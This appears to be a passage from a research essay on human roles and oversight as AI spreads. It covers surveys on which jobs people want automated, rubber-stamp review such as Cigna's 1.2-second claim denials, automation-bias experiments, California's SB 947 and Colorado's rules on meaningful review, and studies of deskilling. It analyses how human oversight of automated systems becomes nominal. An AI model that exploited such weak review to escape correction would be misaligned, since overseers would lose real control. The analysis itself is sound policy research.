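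These wishes did not match what people were using AI for. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of usage of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. Some of those occupations may employ few people, and the usage data are nearly two years old. Still, the mismatch suggests that something other than workers' wishes, such as what chatbots were good at, determined where AI spread first.

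Wheeler and colleagues asked a similar question about everyday life. They surveyed 289 US adults who had already used AI, and gave each person one scenario from each of nine areas, including travel, personal finance and mental health. When asked how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it, people chose "none" in 32% of the mental health scenarios and 10% of the travel ones, and "the entire amount" in 25% of the communication scenarios and 10% of the mental health ones.

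Participants also described how they wanted AI to work, and the researchers emphasise that many wanted to keep the final decision. One wanted AI to find appointment times but get approval before confirming any. But only about 9% of the descriptions explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say, while 48% asked for AI to carry out the task itself. People might have asked for approval more often if the survey had prompted them. Or people may insist on human control mainly when someone else's AI is making a decision about them, and care less when they are delegating their own chores.

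Therapy offers a test of whether people who object to AI in a role avoid using it. In the 2025 Pew survey, 36% of Americans wanted AI to have no role in mental health support. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026. These figures are compatible, because the users could all come from the 46% who accepted at least a small role for AI. Use was much higher in CIP's international *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, where two-thirds of participants used AI for emotional support every month. If the share is close to that in the general population of some countries, therapists there could keep their legal monopoly while most people used chatbots for emotional support.

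People can also use AI without approving of it. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, according to Rutgers. Over the same period, confidence that AI would act in the public interest barely moved from 46%, and the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Among daily users, 48% were worried about AI, about the same as in the population as a whole. Some users have little choice, since 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI.

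The same pattern appears across age groups. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 use AI more than older people do, but are also more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves. People in general have not come to like AI more as it has become far more capable. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in summer 2023.

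Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do somewhat more of that task, even after accounting for their trust in AI and other factors. They surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether using AI changed people's minds or whether people who already wanted to hand over a task were more likely to try AI for it. If using AI does change minds, it could weaken resistance one task at a time even while people's overall opinion of AI stayed negative.

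People could also become more opposed to automation. Riley has pointed out that people can easily accept it hypothetically but may be less comfortable when it happens. His survey did not ask participants about their own jobs. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In May, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, that would get closer to people's real commitments. They ask how much better AI judges or autonomous weapons would have to perform before people accepted them, and they add a donation task with real money at stake.

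Most people never get to make the choices in the Rutgers survey. A bank decides whether AI assesses its loans, and a parole board or a legislature decides whether AI has a say in parole. Public refusal affects these decisions mainly through law and politics, and regulation already has reasonable public support. In the survey, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, and about three-quarters wanted employers and companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about workers or customers. But disclosure is the weakest protection lawmakers have tried, so broad support for it does not mean people would also pay for roles reserved for humans.

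### Whether the protected roles carry power

Power is not the reason people most want to keep certain roles human. Clergy, therapists, funeral directors, artists and athletes matter a great deal to the people they serve, and keeping these roles human would preserve some human influence over culture. But few of these workers could change what a government or a large company does by refusing to work. Childcare workers have more leverage than they might seem to, because many parents can't go to work without them, but that leverage would shrink if employers no longer needed the parents.

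The public does resist automating some roles that carry political power. Administrative law judges score almost as high as therapists on the repugnance scale, and most Americans want AI to play no role in governing. The occupations that the public resists automating also pay more than others on average, so they are not all economically marginal.

Support for keeping humans in the work that surrounds those decisions is much weaker. Most Americans would let AI help find suspects and search benefit claims for fraud, and they have little objection to AI filing records or planning transport systems. A human judge might then rule on a case that software had selected, investigated and summarised. Opposition to autonomous weapons is also fairly mild in most of the nine countries surveyed, even though soldiers who can refuse orders are one of the main obstacles to a coup.

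Hardly anyone minds automating the jobs of file clerks and switchboard operators, perhaps because these workers have little individual power. But implicit alignment comes from institutions needing large numbers of ordinary workers. If AI took over every occupation that a majority would let it take once it was better and cheaper than people, employers and governments would need far fewer workers, even if every priest, therapist and judge kept their job.

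## When the human only approves what the machine decided

Many people who would let AI gather evidence, score applicants and draft recommendations still want a human to make the final decision. But if that human would never reach a different answer from the machine, the oversight is nominal and doesn't satisfy the argument's third premise.

Outsiders find it hard to detect oversight in name only, because careful and careless reviewers can leave nearly the same record. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who reads every file will approve about 99 of every 100 outputs, while one who reads none will approve all 100. An employer or a regulator could learn more by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct.

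### Who decides and who takes the blame

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner used the term quasi-automation for systems that run entirely automatically except that a human rubber-stamps the result. Wagner's examples include border searches based on airline passenger records and content moderation on social media. Part of the problem is that legal rules on automated decisions often apply only when no human takes part, so an organisation may be able to escape them by adding someone who clicks "approve".

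Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna came close to only approving what software had decided. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company would pay for. Doctors then signed off the mismatches in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process did not deny anyone care because it only concerned payment for treatment patients had already received. That affects how much harm the refusals did, but the doctors still weren't making the decisions, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The software was quite simple, which shows that people can end up rubber-stamping a machine's decisions when they review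 them too quickly, even if the machine is no cleverer than they are.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described how a human can take the blame for an automated system they had little control over, and so protect the system and the company behind it. She named this after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The usual example is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Vasquez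 was looking down at a phone until about a second before the impact.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and she eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The Board named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little about operator complacency. Vasquez bore some of the blame, since her job was to watch the road and she could have braked. But Uber had designed a job that required her to watch a machine for hours while rarely having to intervene, which people are bad at.

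Quasi-automation concerns who decides, while a moral crumple zone concerns who takes the blame, and either can occur without the other. Cigna's doctors barely decided anything, but most of the public criticism fell on the company. Vasquez had the power to change the outcome and took most of the legal blame. Who decides matters more directly for gradual disempowerment, but blame may help explain why some human roles survive. A company might keep a person in a role that AI could fill if that person bears the liability, so the role's survival would be little evidence of human influence.

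### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight and argued that they can do harm as well as fail. According to Green, people mostly can't do what the policies ask, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The promise of oversight also makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because it can answer every objection by pointing to the human who is supposed to catch the mistakes. When something does go wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can blame that human.

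The second criticism depends on what the agency would have done without the oversight rule. If it would have dropped a risk-scoring tool that it couldn't defend without a human reviewer, the rule helped put the tool into use. But if it would have run the tool with no reviewer, even a weak rule may have prevented a few mistakes. Green's evidence is much stronger on how badly people perform as overseers than on what agencies would have done without the rules.

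Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that experiments support the proposed kind of oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it. By contrast, a system can comply with the EU's AI Act even if its overseers never use their veto.

### What reviewers do when the machine is wrong

Experiments on automation bias mostly support Green's pessimism about whether people notice a machine's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received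 only sound advice, even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course in using AI. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study of hiring. They asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified candidates of different races, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. People with no AI, or an unbiased one, chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the AI strongly favoured one group, participants followed it up to 90% of the time. A company whose recruiters did the same could truthfully report that humans made every hiring decision, even though the software determined who got most of the jobs.

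Experienced reviewers catch more of a machine's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

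The design of the review also affects how many errors people catch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to let wrong suggestions through. Paying participants for accuracy made no consistent difference. In most workplaces, objecting also takes more work than approving, since a reviewer can approve with one click but has to write a reason to object.

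The best contrary evidence comes from real work at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores the calls. For a time, a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the calls from that period and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had information about the family that the score did not reflect. The hiring participants had little information beyond the recommendation and some closely matched CVs, which may explain much of the difference.

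So premise 3 can hold, but whether it does seems to depend more on what the human knows and how the job works than on simply having a human there.

### When overriding the machine makes things worse

A reviewer who does override the machine may still make its decisions less accurate. Suppose software decides 1,000 yes-or-no benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer then overrides 20% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones. This corrects 10 errors but adds 19 new ones (2% of 950), so the total rises from 50 to 59.

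This happens because right outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones. If the machine errs at a rate *e*, and the reviewer overrides a share *w* of wrong outputs and a share *r* of right ones, review reduces the number of errors only when

*e* × *w* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

If the software is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to reduce the total number of errors. This reviewer is only 10 times as likely. The required ratio rises as the software becomes more accurate. If it made only 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, the ratio would have to exceed 99, and the same reviewer would remove 2 errors and add about 20.

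*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen results when the AI was better.

The example treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If the 10 errors the reviewer removed were wrongful refusals that would have left families without money for rent, and the 19 new ones were small overpayments, the review might be well worth having. Premise 3 is also about human influence rather than accuracy, and this reviewer had real influence, changing 29 outcomes, though often badly. A defender of human roles can accept some loss of accuracy in return for that influence, but has to admit that it is a loss and that it grows as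 the machines get better.

The example also shows why a count of overrides is a poor measure of oversight. An auditor who saw 29 overrides in 1,000 cases might conclude that the reviewer was using independent judgement. To tell whether that judgement was good, the auditor would need to know which of the 1,000 outputs were wrong.

### How California's review requirement shrank

The history of California's new law on automated firing shows how legislators can weaken a requirement for real review as they draft it. One version of its predecessor, the 2025 bill SB 7, would have barred employers from relying primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The version the legislature passed barred only sole reliance and required a human in the loop when an employer relied primarily on AI, according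 to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. In his veto message, which appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the follow-up bill, *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), he objected that SB 7 required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and restricted useful practices such as judging staff mainly by customer ratings. He did not mention human review in the message.

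Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the new bill, SB 947, in February 2026. It would require "independent verification" when employers use automated systems to help fire or discipline people, according to his office's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*. The March version was stricter than later versions. If an employer used a system's output even to assist in a decision to discipline or fire someone, a human reviewer had to investigate independently and compile supporting evidence. Workers or their unions could sue for damages, including punitive damages.

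Manufacturers objected to the investigation. In *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, their trade association argued that a manager could easily investigate a single case, but that firms with thousands of workers use these systems for routine matters such as attendance. It said that investigating would greatly slow discipline and make personnel staff repeat work the AI had already done. This describes the delay and extra work fairly, but a reviewer who never repeats any of the work cannot discover that the machine got it wrong.

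McNerney agreed in April to narrow the duty to cases where an employer "primarily relies" on the system's output. The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) shows that the bill still included the independent investigation and the right to sue in early June. Amendments on 16 June removed the right to sue, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

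The largest cut to the review itself came in the final amendments, which LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates to 21 August, ten days before the legislature finished with the bill. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that these amendments replaced the independent investigation with a duty to "corroborate" the decision. They also deleted a ban on making employment decisions with software that predicts workers' behaviour. Employees would now get a description of the data behind a decision instead of a copy of the data. The bill now covered employees but not independent contractors, and the employer's duties no longer extended to "deactivation", the word ride-hailing companies use for firing a driver, so it probably no longer protects most of those drivers.

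One change in August, by contrast, made the rules harder to evade. If the Commissioner or a prosecutor shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must now prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Without that clause, "primarily" would have been a much bigger loophole, because only the employer knows how much weight it gave a score.

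When the legislature passed the bill, State Senator Jerry McNerney's office promised "verification" in its press release, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, but no longer called it independent. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), unions sponsored the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. The law takes effect in July 2027.

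### What the California reviewer has to look at

Summaries of the law differ on what counts as corroboration. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) tells employers that the reviewer must use information from outside the system. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) wrote that the reviewer may use the data that produced the output.

CDF is right. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, requires the reviewer to corroborate the decision using data "collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output" or other relevant information. The statute lists personnel files, managers' evaluations, work samples and witness interviews as sources a reviewer may consult, but the second "or" lets an employer comply without any of them.

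In support of the bill, the Senate committee cited the case of Mr Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles. He was eight months into a three-year contract when his entry pass stopped working. Staff then received automated orders to cut off his access and escort him out, and neither his manager nor the director could stop the process. It took three weeks to find the cause. A previous manager, whom the company had laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system, so the system treated him as a former employee.

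The new law might not have covered Diallo, since he was a contractor and the software was issuing orders, not scores. But even if it had, a reviewer who checked his dismissal against the system's own data would have seen his contract listed as lapsed and corroborated the mistaken dismissal. Checking an output against the data behind it can catch the machine's faulty reasoning but not false data. The reviewer could have found the error by calling Diallo's manager, which SB 947 permits but doesn't require.

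The law still gives a conscientious reviewer some power. If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or fire anyone. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it primarily relied on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and must name someone to contact. But the penalty is only $500 per violation, and an employee who suspects that nobody read the file now has to persuade an official to take up the case. A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement if the agreement includes its own protection from algorithmic management.

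### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which the governor signed in May 2026, replaced a stricter 2024 law that never came into force. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, describes the new Act as a narrower framework centred on transparency. The Act applies to technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them.

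The state's attorney general therefore had to define influence, and industry groups wanted a narrow definition. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if they refer to the tool's output. Managers who rubber-stamp that output would usually meet this standard, because nominal overseers usually have full authority on paper. The US Chamber of Commerce also asked the state to narrow its draft presumption of influence (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

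If an employer reviews a score or ranking before or while making a decision, the rules that the attorney general adopted in November presume that it influenced the decision. Matt Staney, who writes a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the details in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the score or ranking, and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager who studies work samples and interviews every candidate can probably rebut it, even after seeing the AI's scores, but one who simply hires the top name on a ranked list can't.

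Colorado's list describes real review far better than California's "corroborate" does, but the presumption only determines whether the Act applies. An employer who can't rebut it has broken no rule. The employer must then explain the tool's role to rejected candidates within 30 days and, if a candidate asks, complete a human review within 45 days without any help from AI. Colorado therefore allows rubber-stamping as long as employers disclose the tool and offer a proper review afterwards, though few rejected applicants may ask for one. California requires a human check before every dismissal based mainly on a machine's output, but the check can be much less thorough.

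One item on Colorado's list could backfire. It lets employers cite decisions that went against the AI's output as evidence of independent review. A reviewer who never disagrees does look suspicious, but this also gives employers a reason to have staff reject a few recommendations just to create that evidence. Overrides made without regard to whether the machine was right add many more errors than they remove.

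Nobody knows yet how either state's approach will work. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's Act with a separate set of California privacy regulations on automated decisions. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. But Staney reports that a court has suspended enforcement of the Colorado law until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### How European courts looked behind the human

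European judges have dealt with the same problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, because companies could argue that any human involvement meant a decision was not "solely" automated.

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, tried a version of this argument. It sold banks scores that estimated how likely people were to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The EU court was also worried about a gap in the law, since the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would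 have had no duty to explain the bank's decision.

The ruling makes the bank employee's signature much less important, because what matters is how far the outcome depends on the score. This is close to the practical test for nominal oversight, although national courts still have to decide what counts as "strongly".

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. The company said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed because Uber had not shown what the reviewers actually did or what qualified them to do it, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The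 court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, so it treated the dismissals as automated. In Ola's case, the lower court had already found that the company used a fully automated process to deduct money from drivers' pay.

These drivers won because they could sue and because the court expected Uber to produce evidence about its reviewers. SB 947 places a similar burden of proof on employers, but California's legislators removed the right to sue from the bill and probably excluded most drivers from its coverage.

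### What a real review needs

The experiments, statutes and rulings point to much the same conditions for effective review. A reviewer needs information that the machine did not supply. Allegheny's hotline staff had it, but someone who checked Diallo's dismissal against the system's own data would not have. Reviewers may also do better if they form a view before seeing the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people do this, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice, but participants liked them less than simpler ones, so staff who can choose their own software will probably not choose them.

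Time is the easiest condition to check. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 refusals, at 1.2 seconds each. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for the two months. A regulator who knows the number of cases and reviewers can often rule out real review without opening any files.

Reviewers also have to be able to do the task themselves, which becomes harder if they lose their skills while the machine does the work. The Pakistani trial suggests that training people about AI is no substitute for that competence. And reviewers need the authority to change the outcome when they disagree. Diallo's director could see that the system was wrong but couldn't stop it from forcing him out.

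Lawmakers have most neglected the condition that reviewers must not suffer for disagreeing with the machine. In 2024 a former Cigna medical director, Debby Day, told ProPublica that managers had threatened to fire her for working too slowly, while Cigna said it did not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp refusals. SB 947 bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under the law, but it does not clearly protect a reviewer who rejects more of the system's recommendations than the employer would like. Colorado's list, as Staney reports it, covers information, time, expertise and authority but not protection for reviewers who disagree. Even without an explicit threat, it is safer for a reviewer to approve what everyone else approves, because they can usually blame the software for a wrong approval but not for a wrong override.

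## Whether keeping the role keeps the skill

Reviewers need to be able to do the task themselves, and premise 4 of the argument for resistance assumes that people who keep their roles keep that ability. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why they might lose it.

Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator takes over if something goes wrong. The operator gets no practice while the computer is in control, so someone who used to run the plant well may have become a beginner again. The plant is also probably behaving strangely when the operator takes over, and dealing with that takes more skill than usual.

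Classroom training is a poor substitute for practice, because people learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing what happens. Watching the computer doesn't help much either. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

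Many operators in 1983 had run plants by hand before computers arrived. Bainbridge warned that automated plants were relying on those skills and that later operators would not have them. Automation can cause deskilling, in which a person loses the ability to do a task unaided because a machine now does it. But someone who starts work after the machine arrives may never learn the task. People can also keep the physical side of a skill while losing the judgement that goes with it.

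### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence that AI deskills experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with almost 28 years' experience on average, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen. The centres turned the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

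In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Factors other than AI could explain some of the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The biggest falls were at the two centres that had been finding the most adenomas, and unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average even without AI. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

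The decline also seems too fast to be explained by forgetting. Doctors with decades of experience probably would not lose a fifth of their skill in three months while still doing almost half of their examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, they might recover quickly once the AI was gone.

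A Norwegian trial gives some support to this idea. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, differences small enough to be due to chance. But the AI had not improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

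*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse while they use it regularly is suggestive, and there is hardly any evidence that the damage lasts.

### Pilots who could still fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked alongside automation for much longer than doctors have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged about 18,000 hours of flying, mostly in aircraft with computers that handled the navigation.

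The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well, although only two of the 16 ever practised flying without the autopilot or the display that told them how to steer. Even without these aids, they almost never strayed off course while approaching the airport area. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% when the autopilot was flying, but with so few pilots, the difference could be due to chance.

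The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of where they were. Without the flight computer and its map, seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing if they couldn't see the runway, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one completed the whole exercise without a navigation error.

The pilots also had trouble working out what was wrong when instruments failed. All 16 noticed something odd when their altimeter gave false readings, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 drifted from their assigned altitude. When the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

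This pattern is worrying for human oversight because a reviewer's job is mostly to notice and diagnose problems. A doctor might still be able to operate but get worse at recognising when the AI has recommended the wrong operation.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had always flown without automation. Some of the 16 may never have been good at diagnosing failures. But the results fit a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. In that experiment, pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their hand skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and keep track of a flight.

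Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, so how people supervise a machine may affect how much skill they keep. All the pilots had learned to fly by hand before they started relying on computers, and Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring findings about hand skills may not apply to pilots who get less of that training.

### People who learn with AI from the start

The Next Web article *Never-skilling* uses its title to describe what happens when a novice relies on AI and never becomes good at the job. Most of the experimental evidence comes from programming.

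In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored about four points lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the developers working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

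More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the AI group did worse at every level of experience. So never-skilling can also affect experts when their job requires them to learn something new.

Reviewing an AI's work seems to teach people less than doing the work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code and let them accept or reject each change, while others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The agent group built better games but understood their own code much less well. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the agent group did not do much better than the chatbot group, even though it started with better code.

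Oertel and Klünder (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested a task even closer to a reviewer's job. They had 35 students, academics and developers write one program with an AI chatbot and one without, then look for planted faults. Participants found 11% more faults in the code they had written themselves and completed the task 20% faster. If this also holds in the workplace, a programmer who moves from writing code to approving it will become worse at approving it.

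AI can also get in the way of practising something people already know. In an experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI chatbot and some without. When the researchers took the chatbot away, the people who had used it solved 71% of the remaining problems, while the others solved 77%. An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, but it may have excluded more of the weaker participants from the group without AI.

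Liu's experiment took participants about 15 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's took about an hour. Experiments this short can show that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them, but not whether someone who uses AI every day for five years ends up less capable. That person might learn the missing skills later or learn other things from the AI.

### When AI helps people learn

In Shen and Tamkin's study, the seven participants who asked the assistant only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had it write everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may simply have been more interested. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with many more people. Participants who asked mainly for hints later solved 76% of the problems on their own, about the same as people who had never had AI, while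 those who asked for answers solved 65%. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

In these experiments, AI did little or no harm when people kept doing the thinking, but it didn't make them better at working alone. The best place to look for such an improvement is again colonoscopy. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found growths in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI and 39.5% while they used it. The rate was 36.3% after they lost access to it, but the improvement over the rate before AI disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients and other factors. Some of these doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

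Two other colonoscopy studies are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better without it than conventionally trained doctors, but the study included only six doctors. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, as summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors maintained their unaided detection rates after AI was introduced, and those who already found many adenomas improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But doctors tend to improve with three more years of experience anyway, so the AI may not have caused the improvement.

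People who can choose how to use AI often choose the way that teaches them least. In Liu's experiment, 61% of the participants who had the chatbot used it mainly to get answers. The students in Balepur's study preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less well. A company that wants its staff to learn from AI would probably have to restrict how they use it.

### Where the next experts come from

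Even if today's experts keep their skills, those skills will disappear when they retire unless other people have learned them. The Next Web reports that companies are hiring fewer juniors. Companies also cut junior jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a weak economy, so we can't tell from this trend how much AI has contributed. But AI does give employers a reason to hire fewer juniors. Employers have traditionally recovered part of the cost of training juniors from the simple work they do while learning, such as summarising documents or fixing small bugs. If AI does that work more cheaply, a junior becomes mostly an expense, and an employer may prefer to hire experts whom someone else has trained.

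The consequences of hiring fewer recruits could take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession has 3,000 members who each work for 30 years, so it needs 100 recruits a year. If employers hire only 50 a year for a decade, the profession shrinks by 500 people. The missing people would all have had less than ten years' experience, so the number of more experienced members is unchanged. The shortage of experienced people grows over the following decade, even if employers go back to hiring 100 recruits a year, because new recruits need years to gain that experience.

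Reserving a role for humans helps preserve the skill to some extent. If the law requires a licensed doctor, somebody has to keep training doctors, whereas no such law protects junior programmers. But a reserved role often covers only the final decision. California requires health insurers to have a clinician decide on refusals, but insurers can hire clinicians who learned medicine elsewhere. A law firm could keep all its partners to sign off on documents while AI took over the research and drafting that used to teach partners the job.

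*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people develop elite skills, found that newer cohorts already practice differently from older ones, in a way consistent with AI use. The difference did not come from established users taking up AI. But the study's tests can't prove that AI caused it.

It is also unclear whether whole professions are becoming less capable. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that AI companies' usage data don't show what people could do without AI. Experiments measure this, but only in narrow groups. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of their ability. Without such data, members of a profession might not notice that it had stopped producing experts until those experts were needed.

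### How a job of reviewing wears down skill

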